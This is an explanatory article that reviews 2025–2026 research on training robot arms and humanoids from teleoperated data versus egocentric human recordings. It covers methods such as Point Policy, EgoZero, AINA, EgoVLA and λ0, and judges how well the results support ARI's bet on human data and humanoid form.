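An operator using Open-TeleVision can't feel what the robot touches, which Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation, especially when the robot's hand hides the object from its cameras. *DexDirect* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. Ten people used three systems on five tasks for equal amounts of time. They recorded 28 successful demonstrations with AnyTeleop and 481 with DexDirect, where a person guides the robot's arm by hand. With AnyTeleop, they failed to erase a whiteboard because they struggled to keep the eraser pressed steadily against it. They also failed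 to type on a keyboard because the robot's delayed response made a single press register several times. Guiding the arm by hand removes much of the problem of judging contact, but the person has to stand next to the robot.

Bunny-VisionPro tries to restore some of the operator's sense of touch with vibration motors that cost $1.20 each. When sensors in the robot's fingertips measure pressure, the motors vibrate on the operator's fingers. Five untrained people tried it on two tasks, and their success rates stayed the same or improved in nine of ten comparisons. They still found it hard to notice subtle changes when the robot touched something lightly. The team had recorded its training data before it built the device, so the experiments don't show whether giving the operator touch feedback leads to better policies.

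Recording in many different places is harder. An operator with a headset can work from anywhere, and one of Open-TeleVision's operators controlled a robot in San Diego from Boston, about 3,000 miles away. But the robot has to be in the room where the task is done, along with someone to reset the scene and deal with falls. According to *EgoHumanoid* (2026), this keeps most robot data in laboratories. Open-TeleVision's H1 always picked up cans in the part of a 12 cm square that its examples covered well, but became unreliable towards the edges, where it had few or no examples. Pinto's tests in homes had also shown the value of recording in many places. Ze and colleagues' equipment helps a little, since the headset and trackers cost about $1,000 and take a minute to set up, but it is still hard to take a humanoid into hundreds of kitchens.

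### Why researchers still use it

The main advantage of teleoperated data is that it already matches the robot's cameras and motors. If retargeting puts a hand 3 cm too far to the left, the operator moves it back, and the recording contains both the correction and a successful grasp. When software converts a recording of a person into robot movements afterwards, no one is there to notice the error. The operator's corrections also teach the policy to recover from mistakes.

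In the EgoHumanoid-V2 experiments, a policy trained on 50 robot demonstrations scored 63% at closing a laptop, while one trained on 200 recordings of people scored 53%. For pulling a curtain, the scores were 57% and 53%. The scores give credit for partly completed tasks. With 20 trials per policy, these gaps could be chance, but the policies trained on robot data achieved at least similar results with a quarter as many examples.

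Using more human recordings can cancel out the labour saved on each one. A robot demonstration of closing the laptop took 2.92 times as much labour as a human one, so the 200 human recordings took about 37% more labour than the 50 robot demonstrations. For the curtain, where teleoperation was slower, the human recordings took 27% less. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on the task, even before counting the price of the robot.

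Leading robot models still rely on data from robots. Ze and colleagues credit the abilities of π0 and π0.5, two prominent vision-language-action models, to good systems for collecting that data. Chen and colleagues started from π0.5, so even when they trained a policy for a new task only on recordings of people, the model had already learned from robot data.

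## Can a robot learn a task from recordings of people?

A robot can learn short tasks from recordings of people, such as putting bread on a plate or opening a drawer, and in some experiments it needed no robot data. Pinto and Wang both published research on this around the time they founded ARI. Pinto's group at NYU represented the hand, the gripper and the objects as points in space, which are the same whether the fingers are skin or metal. Wang's group at UC San Diego, which included Cheng, trained models on human and robot movements expressed in the same format. ARI never disclosed whether it used either method.

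### What a recording of a person leaves out

Behaviour cloning needs a robot's observations and actions, and a video of someone picking up a cup contains neither. Software has to estimate where the fingers went and then work out how the robot's motors could produce the same result, even though the video doesn't record force. The video also shows a human arm instead of the robot's, often from a camera that moves with the wearer's head. People also move several times faster than a robot under remote control.

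Researchers have addressed these differences separately. *HuGe* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, lists several remedies, including retargeting the motion, erasing the human arm from the picture, drawing a robot in its place and masking the body. The system in *HumanEgo* (2026) replaces the arm in the picture with a virtual gripper. Methods also differ in how much robot data they need. In pretraining, a model learns from people first and from robot demonstrations later, while co-training uses both together. *EgoX* (2026) cites work that transfers skills without demonstrations on the target robot, which was the goal of Pinto's group.

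### From a hand on a cup to a gripper command

Haldar and Pinto (2025), in *Point Policy*, started from the fact that a hand and a gripper move through the same three-dimensional space. They filmed people with two fixed cameras at the table where a Franka robot arm, which has a two-fingered gripper, would later do the task. Suppose that someone picks up a cup by its handle:

1. A hand detector finds the tips of the thumb and index finger in both camera images. Each image gives a line from its camera to the fingertip, and the fingertip is where the two lines meet. This is triangulation. Say that it puts the thumb at (40, 10, 12) and the index finger at (48, 10, 12), in centimetres from the robot's base.
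2. The midpoint, (44, 10, 12), becomes the gripper's position. The gripper counts as closed if the fingertips are less than 7 cm apart. Here they are 8 cm apart, so the label is "open".
3. The software compares the hand with its pose in the first frame. If the hand has turned by 20°, the gripper should turn by 20° from its own starting pose.
4. The software places a fixed pattern of points around this gripper pose, as if the gripper were there instead of the hand.
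5. A person marks a few points on the cup, perhaps on the rim and handle, in one frame of one recording. A vision model finds the same points in the other recordings, and another model follows them through each video.
6. A transformer learns from the last ten positions of all these points to predict where the gripper points will go over the next 20 steps, about three seconds, and whether the gripper should be open.
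7. On the robot, the software converts the predicted points back into a position and rotation for the gripper. The robot receives a new command six times a second.

When the person's fingertips come within 3 cm of each other on the handle, the label changes to "closed", so the policy learns to shut the gripper there. The policy receives only points, not images.

However, the 7 cm rule can mislabel a grip on a wide object. If someone holds an 8 cm mug around its body, their fingertips stay more than 7 cm apart, so the label would stay "open" throughout. The demonstrator would have to hold the mug by its handle or rim, or an engineer would have to raise the limit.

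Haldar and Pinto recorded 190 demonstrations, 20 or 30 for each of eight tasks, such as folding a towel and putting a bottle on a rack. Using Point Policy, the robot succeeded in 106 of 120 trials (88%). The best of four other methods used an image of the scene and succeeded in 16 trials, while behaviour cloning from ordinary colour images succeeded in one. With objects that were not in the recordings, Point Policy succeeded in 82 of 110 trials, but in only 4 of 10 with a new broom.

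Point Policy depended on accurate positions. When Haldar and Pinto replaced triangulation with depth-camera readings, success on three tasks fell from 54 of 60 trials to none. P3-PO, an earlier method, also uses points but predicts robot actions directly. Giving it triangulated positions raised its successes on the same tasks from 0 to 44. Most of Point Policy's lead over P3-PO therefore came from better measurement rather than from predicting points.

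Simply mixing robot data with recordings of people can make a policy less successful. On four tasks, policies trained only on recordings of people succeeded in 53 of 60 trials, and those trained on the same number of teleoperated robot demonstrations succeeded in 43. Policies trained on both succeeded in 45, and success at standing a bottle upright fell from 16 of 20 trials to 8. Haldar and Pinto explain that some of the movements were hard to teleoperate, which made the robot data noisy, and that people and robots may do the same task in different ways.

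Reducing a scene to points also discards information. If nobody has marked a glass that stands between the gripper and the cup, the policy has no way to avoid it. The setup also needs two calibrated cameras, so recording is limited to one table.

### Smart glasses instead of fixed cameras

*EgoZero* (Liu, Adeniji and colleagues, 2025) moved the recording out of the laboratory by using Meta's Project Aria research glasses. The demonstrator wears no other equipment and can do the task anywhere. But these glasses have no depth sensor, and their cameras' views overlap too little for reliable triangulation.

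The team used the movement of the wearer's head instead. As someone walks up to a cup, the camera views it from many positions, which can serve as many cameras as long as the cup stays still. For each marked point, the software looks for the position *q* that minimises

Σ_i ‖*u*_i − *P*_i(*q*)‖ + λ*q*_z

Here *u*_i is where the point appears in frame *i*, and *P*_i(*q*) is where it should appear if its true position is *q*, given where the head was at that moment. The actual formula also reduces the influence of very large errors. The second term favours nearer positions because the point-tracking software tends to lag behind the camera, which makes objects seem too far away.

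The policy receives only this one position for the cup and uses it for the whole task. If someone moved the cup during the reach, the robot would keep reaching for the old position. The finger positions were also off by 1 to 2 cm, even after the team combined the glasses' estimate of the palm with another model's estimate of the fingers. This error rules out tasks such as inserting a plug.

For each of seven tasks, people recorded 100 demonstrations in about 20 minutes, in two or three places with tables of different heights. None of the recordings were made where the team tested the robot. The robot was again a Franka arm with a gripper, with an iPhone as its camera. It succeeded in 74 of 105 trials (70%). Results ranged from 13 of 15 for opening an oven to 9 of 15 for sweeping a board or putting a book on a shelf.

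Learning directly from images failed in all 105 trials. A simpler policy, which learned only where to grasp and where to let go and moved in a straight line between the two, succeeded in 34. It did nearly as well on the oven, but its straight path made it try to drag the bread onto the plate.

The team also tested EgoZero with parts removed or replaced. Normally, training randomly shifted each recording by up to 50 cm and rotated it by up to 30° so that the policy would work from new viewpoints. Without these changes, the robot failed every trial. It also failed every trial when the team replaced triangulation with a model that estimated depth from a single image, with errors of more than 5 cm. EgoZero's success therefore depended on several steps, each with little room for error.

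Kurihara, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), who have no connection to Pinto's group, reused the method in *EgoReveal*. It picked up partly hidden objects 35% of the time in one setup and 45% in another. Those rates rose to 85% and 90% after they added a second arm that moved the camera to a better view. They taught this skill from recordings made with the glasses too.

### Five fingers, and one demonstration at the robot's table

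A thumb and index finger map easily onto a two-fingered gripper. *Dexterity from Smart Lenses* (Guzey, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents AINA, a system for a robot hand with five fingers. Most of the authors worked at Meta, while Pinto listed NYU as his affiliation. The paper appeared in November 2025, about half a year before Meta bought his company, so people at Meta already knew this side of his work well.

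AINA uses the newer Aria Gen 2 glasses, which track the hands themselves and have two front cameras with overlapping views. This makes it possible to calculate depth in every frame:

*Z* = *fB*/*d*

*Z* is the distance to a point, *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras, and *d* is how many pixels the point shifts from one image to the other. If *f* is 500 pixels, *B* is 10 cm and *d* is 100 pixels, the point is 50 cm away, and an error of one pixel in *d* changes the calculated distance by about half a centimetre. Because AINA can measure distance this way, it can follow an object after it starts moving, which EgoZero could not.

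The software represents the scene as 500 points on the objects and one on each of the five fingertips. The policy uses one second of these points' positions to predict the next three seconds of fingertip movement. The robot has a Kinova arm and an Ability Hand, a prosthesis with six degrees of freedom that is about the size of a human hand. Software calculates the arm and finger joint positions together so that the robot's fingertips follow the predicted paths.

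For each task, people recorded 50 demonstrations with the glasses in about ten minutes. AINA also needs a person to do the task once at the robot's table, in front of the robot's cameras. This takes less than a minute and doesn't involve moving the robot. The software uses this recording to line up the others, which come from tables of different heights and face in arbitrary directions. If a cup's centre is at (20, 5, 75) in a kitchen recording and at (50, 10, 90) at the robot's table, the software shifts every point in the kitchen recording by (30, 5, 15). It also turns each recording about the vertical axis until the starting hand poses match.

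Guzey and colleagues tested how much this single demonstration contributes, with at least ten trials for each result:

| What the policy learned from | Pressing a toaster lever | Picking up a toy |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstration at the robot's table only | 30% | 10% |
| The glasses recordings only | 0% | 0% |
| Glasses recordings, with the table demonstration used only for alignment | 0% | 10% |
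| Both, but without using the table demonstration for alignment | 60% | 20% |
| Both, with alignment (AINA) | 86% | 86% |

AINA thus needs no robot data, but it still needs someone to demonstrate the task in the place where the robot will work. That single demonstration also strongly affects how the robot performs. When the team raised the work surface by 7 to 17.5 cm and recorded a new demonstration at each height, the robot succeeded in 13 of 30 trials with the toy and 18 of 30 at wiping. Guzey and colleagues call this robust, but for the toy it is half the usual rate. At the greatest height, the demonstrator happened to carry the toy unusually close to the bowl, and the robot copied this and pushed the bowl.

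AINA did much better than policies that used images of the objects. It opened an oven in 12 of 15 trials and a drawer in 11 of 15, while the best image-based policy succeeded in 6 and 1. One reason is that a person's head moves during a recording but the robot's cameras stay still. AINA also worked with new objects of a similar shape, such as another toaster, but struggled when a bag of popcorn replaced the toy.

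The team tested nine tasks in all, including wiping and reorienting objects. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026), by other researchers, describes a version for multi-fingered hands that can also learn from internet video, which Pinto's original method did not use.

### Treating a person as another humanoid

Wang's group kept the images unchanged and made the human and robot actions match. *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treated people as another kind of humanoid with two arms, two hands and a neck. Cheng led the project, and three of the paper's authors worked at Apple.

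People wore an Apple Vision Pro or a Meta Quest 3 headset while doing tasks with their own hands, and the headset recorded the positions of the head, wrists and fingers. The team collected 26,824 of these human demonstrations, about 28 hours at 30 frames a second, and another 1,552 demonstrations by teleoperating humanoid robots.

The policy describes every movement, human or robot, with the same 54 numbers:

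- 18 for the rotations of the head and the two wrists (six each)
- 6 for the positions of the two wrists
- 30 for the positions of the ten fingertips

The headset supplies these numbers directly when a person picks up the cup, and software calculates them from the joint angles when the robot does. Training can then use examples from either source, and the policy learns to predict the next stretch of movement in the shared format. On the robot, software converts the predicted wrist positions into arm angles and retargets the predicted fingertip positions to the robot's hands, much as it does in teleoperation.

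Two further adjustments made the human data more like the robot's. The team slowed human movements by a factor of four, so a reach at 40 cm per second became one at 10 cm per second. It also asked people to sit upright and keep their bodies still, because the robot could not lean or twist as they would. The team left the human arms in the pictures and found that, with enough varied data, random changes to colour and sharpness were sufficient.

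The robot was a Unitree H1 whose legs did not move. Its four tasks were passing a cup from hand to hand, grasping objects from the side, grasping them from above, and pouring. Qiu and colleagues compared their policy with one trained only on robot demonstrations:

| Task | Robot data only, unfamiliar settings | Human and robot data, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cup | 36 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
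| Grasping from the side | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Grasping from above | 15 of 70 | 29 of 70 |
| Pouring | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All four | 59 of 170 (35%) | 101 of 170 (59%) |

This is a relative gain of 71%, although the paper describes it as nearly 100%. In settings like those in the robot demonstrations, success rose only from 42 to 49 of 60, a difference that could be due to chance. The recordings of people evidently added variety, which Pinto's earlier experiments in homes had found to be what robots needed most.

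"Unfamiliar" settings are those missing from the robot data, though some appeared in the human recordings. At least for passing the cup, the gain doesn't depend on that overlap, since successes rose from 22 to 36 out of 40 on two tablecloths that appeared in neither kind of data. The human data may not account for the whole gain, however, because the robot-only policy received joint angles as input instead of the shared format.

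The shared format and the slowing both mattered in a small test of grasping from one difficult spot. The complete method succeeded in 4 of 10 trials. Without the slowing, the robot switched erratically between human and robot speed and succeeded once. When the robot's state was given in joint angles instead of the shared format, it never succeeded. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the policy then learned to distinguish human data from robot data and kept a separate behaviour for each. A shared vocabulary of movement tokens would carry the same risk. Letting demonstrators move their bodies freely had a smaller effect, lowering success from 21 to 18 of 40.

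Recording demonstrations with a headset is much faster than teleoperating a robot. A grasping demonstration took about 4 seconds with a headset, including resetting the scene, and 20 seconds by teleoperation. A pouring demonstration took 5 seconds with a headset and 37 seconds by teleoperation.

### EgoVLA: learn from people first, then from the robot

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoVLA*, went further and used recordings that other researchers had already made. Wang and Cheng were co-authors, along with researchers from Nvidia. The team combined four public collections of first-person video in which people handled objects, assembled furniture or used tools. They took three frames a second, which gave about 500,000 pairs of images and actions, or roughly 46 hours of video.

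EgoVLA is a vision-language-action model built on a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. It takes six images covering the last second, a written instruction, and the current position of the wrists and hands. It predicts the next second of wrist movement and describes the shape of each hand with 15 numbers, which come from a standard digital model of the human hand. Given the instruction "pick up the cup", it predicts how a person's hand would approach and close.

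Software can convert this prediction into robot movement, so the model could in principle control a robot. When the team tried this without robot data, the model failed at every task, even tasks that appear in the human videos, such as pouring. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences between people and the robot in appearance, camera position and body. The model was also imprecise on human recordings, where its predicted wrist position was off by about 8 cm on average, more than enough to miss a cup's handle. Some of that error may reflect the many ways a person could do the same thing.

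The team therefore trained the model further on 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of 12 tasks. It translated the robot's movements into the human format by finding the human hand shape that put the fingertips where the robot's were. At run time, a small network translates the model's output from the human format into robot movements.

All the tests took place in a simulator, with a virtual H1 that had two five-fingered hands. The team compared EgoVLA with the same model trained without the human videos:

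| Test | With human videos | Without human videos | With human videos, half the robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven short tasks, familiar backgrounds | 78% | 65% | 48% |
| Five longer tasks, familiar backgrounds | 46% | 27% | 7% |
| Seven short tasks, new backgrounds | 69% | 51% | Not reported |
| Five longer tasks, new backgrounds | 29% | 11% | Not reported |

Human videos helped in all four comparisons. The largest gain was in turning a mug upright, where success rose from 4% to 59%. More varied videos also gave better results, even though some collections had inaccurate hand positions or no descriptions in words.

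But the last column suggests that human video is not a full substitute for teleoperation. In this experiment, a model trained on 46 hours of human video and 50 robot demonstrations per task did worse than one trained on 100 robot demonstrations per task and no human video. Far more human video might change the result, but the team did not test this.

### Recording force from a human hand

None of these methods records how hard a person presses. AINA instead uses a fixed rule. Whenever the predicted thumb comes within 5 cm of another finger, the software squeezes them closer together, which may be adequate for a toy but not for something as fragile as an egg.

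In *Feel the Force*, a June 2025 paper from Pinto's group, Adeniji, Chen and colleagues gave the demonstrator a glove with a touch sensor under the thumb. The sensor was the older AnySkin, although eFlesh came out the same month. The robot, a Franka arm, had a matching sensor on one side of its gripper. Two fixed cameras recorded the hand, and the software converted it into points, as in Point Policy.

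The policy predicts the force along with the movement. When the gripper closes, a simple loop adjusts it until the measured force matches the prediction:

change in gripper closing command = *k* × (predicted force − measured force)

The forces are in the sensor's own units and *k* is 0.001. If the policy predicts 60 for an egg and the sensor reads 20, the gripper's closing command rises by 0.04. If the sensor reads 70, the command falls by 0.01 and the gripper loosens slightly. The loop repeats until the difference is at most 5, and then the policy outputs its next movement.

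After 30 demonstrations per task and no robot data, the robot succeeded in 58 of 75 trials (77%) on five tasks:

| Task | Force prediction | Gripper fully open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Placing soft bread on a plate | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Lifting one plastic cup from a stack | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Placing an egg in a pot | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Placing a bag of crisps on a plate | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
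| Twisting off a bottle cap | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The policy in the right-hand column also received the glove's force readings as input, but it could only open or shut the gripper. It crushed the soft objects and lifted all three cups at once. Another version copied the distance between the person's fingers and failed all 75 trials, because small errors in that distance made the grip unstable. So adding touch readings to a policy's input isn't enough if the policy can't control force.

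The policy may not need the touch readings as an input. In a simple test of lifting bread, a version that predicted the force without receiving touch data succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, as did the full version. The policy had apparently learned how hard to grip at each moment of the task, and the gripper used the sensor to reach that force.

Force data from people also worked better than force data from teleoperation. The same method trained on 30 teleoperated demonstrations per task succeeded in 21 of 75 trials and failed every trial with the egg. Adeniji and colleagues found the forces recorded during teleoperation less reliable, perhaps because the operator could judge the grip only by watching the object deform.

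The system records the strength of the force but not its direction, so it can't distinguish squeezing a cup from the downward pull of its weight. It also depends on fixed cameras, so it loses the main advantage of smart glasses. *FEEL (Force-Enhanced Egocentric Learning)* (2026), a later dataset, pairs first-person video with force-sensing gloves, but its experiments test recognising contact and actions in video rather than controlling a robot.

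### How far the founders' results go

The six projects have more in common than their methods suggest:

| System | Recording device | Human data | Robot data | Robot | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Policy | Two fixed cameras | 190 demonstrations, 8 tasks | None | Arm with gripper | 88% |
| EgoZero | Aria glasses | 100 demonstrations per task | None | Arm with gripper | 70% |
| AINA | Aria Gen 2 glasses | 50 demonstrations per task, plus one at the robot's table | None | Arm with five-fingered hand | 73% to 86% on four tasks |
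| Feel the Force | Touch glove and two fixed cameras | 30 demonstrations per task | None | Arm with gripper | 77% |
| Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy | VR headsets | 26,824 demonstrations | 1,552 demonstrations | H1 upper body | 59% in unfamiliar settings |
| EgoVLA | Existing datasets | About 500,000 image-action pairs | 100 demonstrations per task | Simulated H1 upper body | 78% short, 46% longer |

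The last column can't be used as a ranking because the tasks and tests differ too much. But nearly all the tasks on real robots consisted of one or two actions that a person can finish in a few seconds.

In the five projects that made their own recordings, people repeated a chosen task to train a robot rather than going about ordinary life, and they sometimes sat still or avoided quick head movements. Wang's phrase "learning directly from human experience" suggests something broader. Much larger collections now exist, and *EgoLive* (2026) introduces one with 1,680 hours of people doing real work in homes and shops. It also lists a collection of 10,000 hours from factories, but without movement tracking, so anyone using it with the founders' methods would first have to estimate the hand positions from the video. EgoZero's errors of 1 to 2 cm, even with glasses designed for research, suggest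 that doing this precisely would be hard.

The two founders' results also differ on whether teleoperation is needed. Pinto's group avoided it by narrowing the problem to a few objects with points on them, and in Point Policy, adding robot data made the results worse. Wang's group kept the full image and the humanoid's two hands, and needed robot data. Wang's statement that scaling would come from human experience, "not teleoperation alone", closely fits his own experiments, since both of his systems used a large amount of human data and less robot data.

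None of the six systems had to keep a robot balanced, since the arms stood on fixed bases and the H1 did not use its legs. The founders developed whole-body controllers in separate work, and these papers did not combine them with learning from recordings of people. *EgoHumanoid*, by another group, combines the two approaches by training a walking G1 on human and robot demonstrations. It gives the robot's hands small changes in position to follow and its legs simple walking commands, while a separate controller handles balance.

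## Do independent results support ARI's bet on humanoids and human data?

Independent results from 2026 give good support to ARI's bet on human data but much less to its bet on humanoids. Wang believed that a general-purpose agent would be humanoid and would improve by learning from people, "not teleoperation alone". The second claim implies that recordings of people make robots better, and that more recordings bring larger gains. Some researchers go further than Wang and claim that human recordings can replace robot demonstrations altogether.

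The evidence on humanoids is narrow. The four main studies all used the same robot, the 1.3-metre Unitree G1, and three list the Shanghai Innovation Institute as an affiliation. None of the four tested a full-sized humanoid, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

### Do more human recordings make better humanoids?

The EgoHumanoid system shows where human recordings help most. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, trained a G1 on four tasks: laying a pillow on a bed, pushing rubbish through the hole in a bin, carrying a toy to another table, and putting a toy in a cart and pushing the cart away. For each task, they teleoperated the robot through 100 demonstrations in a laboratory. They also recorded people doing the task 300 times in ordinary places such as homes and shops.

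In the laboratory, adding the human recordings raised the robot's average score from 59% to 78%. In places that appeared only in the human recordings, the score rose from 31% to 82%. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Counting only finished tasks, the average in the new places rose from 12.5% to 69%, with 20 trials per task.

The team also tested the rubbish task in a place that appeared in neither the robot data nor the human recordings. The score was 57.5% with robot data alone, 75% with human recordings from one place, and 82.5% with the same number of recordings from three places. This fits Pinto's earlier finding with cheap robots in homes, but the number of finished trials rose only from 9 to 13 out of 20, which could be chance.

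A group at Alibaba varied the amount of human data while keeping the robot data fixed, which is a better test of whether more human data helps more (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *λ0*). Its model, λ0, is the one that completed 25 of 40 real trials in Xu and colleagues' paper. To collect the human data, people wore a GoPro at the height of the G1's camera, along with a headset and body trackers, while doing 827 kinds of task. The resulting dataset, HumanVerse, has 500 hours of video with matching body and hand movements.

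To turn a recording into training data, software paints out the person's forearms and draws the G1's arms in their place. A G1 that copies a person's pose usually puts its hands in the wrong place, so the software also corrects the movement. It shrinks a digital copy of the person to the G1's height and moves the copy's hands back to where the real hands were. Next, it corrects the robot's pose to allow for its different proportions. It then runs the motion through the controller that will drive the robot, measures how far the hands miss, and adjusts the movement codes over several rounds. On about an hour of data from 50 tasks, the last two corrections cut the average hand error from 17 cm to 3.8 cm.

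The team then trained λ0 with different shares of HumanVerse and tested each version on the same four tasks, such as moving a box and putting away toys:

| Share of HumanVerse | None | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average task progress | 59.9% | 64.2% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Above 5%, each doubling of the data added roughly four percentage points, and the gains had not shrunk by the full 500 hours. If they continued at that rate, a score of 100% would take about five more doublings, to 16,000 hours. This is only an illustration, because gains usually shrink as a score nears its maximum, and each point in the table rests on 40 trials. But collecting that much data is now feasible. Xu and colleagues cite 100,000 hours of egocentric data that Lightwheel AI released in August 2026.

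The kind of recording seems to matter at least as much as the number of hours. λ0 finished 25 of 40 trials with its full training, 9 without HumanVerse, and 20 without the earlier stage of training on seven public datasets of hands and objects. One of those datasets, EgoDex, has more than 800 hours, but it shows what the hands do and not how the body moves to position them. A company that wanted to train humanoids on footage from smart glasses would therefore also have to recover the wearer's body movements, or go without the most useful part of the data.

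*HuGe* gives more mixed results. Its abstract mentions over 2,000 hours of data, of which about 1,350 are recordings of people and the rest come from real or simulated robots. The team trained three versions of a vision-language-action model and tested them on seven simulated humanoid tasks. Two versions improved as they were pretrained on more data, most of it recordings of people. Their success rates rose from 58% and 60% without pretraining to 67% and 65%. The third version's rate fell from 55% to 54%. This version received the robot's posture as text, and the team blames the drop on software that cut the text short.

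*HuGe* tested a real G1 on picking up a cola bottle, carrying it to a bin and crouching to drop it in. After training on 110 robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 13 of 30 trials. Adding 400 recordings of people raised this to 18, and replacing the human arms in the video with robot ones raised it to 20. The improvement is in the same direction as in the other studies, but with 30 trials the whole difference could be chance.

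In all of these studies, the robot-only policy had less data in total, which weakens the comparison. In EgoHumanoid, a human recording took 40 seconds on average and a teleoperated one 62 seconds. The 300 human recordings therefore took about 3.3 hours, enough time for about 190 more robot demonstrations. Those demonstrations might have closed some of the gap in the laboratory, but they would probably have helped much less in unfamiliar homes and shops unless someone took the robot there to record them.

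*HumanEgo*, from the University of Maryland, makes a fairer comparison, though its robots were fixed arms with two-fingered grippers. The team spent 30 minutes recording a person in Aria glasses putting a croissant on a plate and another 30 minutes teleoperating a robot through the same task. A policy trained on the human recordings succeeded in 95% of 40 trials, compared with 65% for the same kind of policy trained on the robot data. Human demonstrations took about 40 seconds each and teleoperated ones about 60, so the policies learned from perhaps 45 and 30 demonstrations respectively. The human demonstrations were also smoother, had fewer pauses and covered more positions on the table.

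### Can they replace robot demonstrations?

Whether human recordings are enough by themselves depends on how precisely the hands have to work. Shi and colleagues trained a version of their policy on human recordings only and tested it in the new places. The percentages below are for finishing the whole task:

| Task | Robot data only | Human data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laying a pillow on a bed | 0% | 95% | 95% |
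| Putting rubbish in a bin | 45% | 80% | 75% |
| Carrying a toy to another table | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Putting a toy in a cart | 5% | 0% | 50% |

The robot demonstrations added nothing on the pillow and rubbish tasks, which begin with the object already in the robot's hands and mostly require it to walk to the right spot. The cart task requires the robot to stop at a shelf and grasp a toy, and for that task neither kind of data was much use alone. The human-only policy reached the shelf every time but grasped the toy in only 1 of 20 trials. The policy trained on both kinds of data succeeded in 12. So the human recordings contained useful information about grasping, but the policy needed examples from the robot's own hand to use it.

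"Human data only" also needs a qualification, since Shi and colleagues started from π0.5, a model that had already learned from robot data.

*ZeroWBC* uses no teleoperated demonstrations at any stage. Its model learned from a public collection of daily activities and five hours of new recordings. A G1 then avoided obstacles in 96% of trials, sat on a sofa in 84%, kicked a ball in 78% and moved a box in 64%, with 50 trials per task. It also sat on chairs in 76% of trials, although the team had removed every chair from the training data.

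These are good results for a humanoid that nobody had teleoperated, but most of the tasks tolerate errors of several centimetres. The exception was the box, which the robot could often lift but then dropped on the way because its hands had little grip and no sense of touch. The controller that moved the joints was also trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Human recordings replaced the teleoperator here, but someone still had to build an accurate simulation of the robot.

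For the box task, two people teleoperating a G1 needed about eight hours to record 100 successful demonstrations. One person with a camera and a motion-capture system recorded 300 in two hours, or about 24 times as many per person-hour.

The Alibaba group ran a similar test on seven tasks, using recordings of people and no robot demonstrations of those tasks. The G1 averaged 76% progress on three tasks that mostly involved moving between places and 52% on four that involved more coordination of the arms and body. As in EgoHumanoid, walking transferred from people more easily than handling objects did. Figure AI reported in *Project Go-Big* that its own humanoids learned to navigate cluttered homes from egocentric human video alone. It planned to gather such video with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 homes.

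Robots that don't have to balance can learn precise handling without robot data. *HumanEgo* succeeded in 92.5% of trials across four tasks, after 30 minutes of human video per task. On one of them, taking apart and restacking three nested cups with a tolerance of about 1 cm, it succeeded 87.5% of the time. The main reason is that the software calculates the position and tilt of the hands relative to each object, for instance 4 cm above a cup's rim and tilted by 20°. This description is the same for a hand and a gripper, and it doesn't change when the camera moves. On a task with a watering hose, a policy that received only ordinary video of the person succeeded 7.5% of the time. Adding the relative positions raised that to 85%.

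*HumanEgo* also rebuilt five competing methods, including Point Policy and EgoZero from Pinto's group, and gave them the same video and tracking software. Their average success rates ranged from 1.9% to 45%. The methods based on points did worst, usually because the gripper arrived beside the object instead of around it. A team has less reason to tune its rivals' methods well, but the results still suggest that the 88% and 70% Pinto's group had reported depended a good deal on its own tasks and equipment. If ARI used points, it would have had to solve this problem.

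*HumanEgo* assumes that an object stays fixed in the gripper once grasped, so it can't handle a cup that slips. It also has not worked with five-fingered hands. No study here combines walking, precise use of the hands, and training without any robot demonstrations, all of which a home humanoid needs.

The largest effort of this kind still uses a small amount of robot data. The American startup Generalist AI announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026. The model learned from over 500,000 hours of physical interaction, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). None of that pretraining data came from robots, so it presumably came from people. To learn a task, GEN-1 then needs about an hour of data from the robot that will do it. Generalist AI says the model adapts to both the task and the robot's body during that hour.

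Recording an hour of data per task is reasonable for a factory that will repeat the task all year. A household with 50 chores would need 50 hours, which is a large demand unless the company can record each chore once and use the data in every home. Training on a lot of human data and then a little robot data is close to what Wang described, and it has worked better than either kind alone in most of the experiments that compared them.

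### Does the robot have to be a humanoid?

The usual argument for humanoids is that people built homes to suit the human body. Stairs, door handles, high shelves and the space between a bed and a wall suit a body with two legs and two arms, and tools from scissors to vacuum cleaners suit five-fingered hands. A robot that can go wherever a person can needs no changes to the house.

ARI's reliance on human data gives a second reason, because a robot shaped like a person should be able to use more of that data. When someone crouches to reach a low cupboard, for example, a humanoid can copy the crouch, the step and the reach together, while a wheeled robot with a lifting column can use only the path of the hand.

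The research supports this second argument less than one might expect. *HumanEgo* transferred skills from a person's thumb and index finger to a two-fingered gripper, and the same trained policy then worked on three makes of robot arm. Pinto's group had also transferred skills from hands to grippers. GEN-1 learned without robot data and runs on robot arms that have no legs or human-like body. The 17 cm error before Alibaba's corrections shows that even a G1 is not a close match for a person. A human shape narrows the embodiment gap, but skills still have to be adapted to the robot, and for hand skills this seems manageable even with a quite different body.

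The tasks in these studies also rarely needed legs. A wheeled robot with two arms and enough vertical reach could lay a pillow on a bed, push a cart, carry a box across a level floor or drop a bottle in a bin. The exceptions, sitting on a sofa and kicking a ball, aren't household chores. The studies show that human data helps humanoids, but none ran the same tasks on a wheeled robot trained with the same human recordings, so we can't tell from them whether humanoids are the best use of the data.

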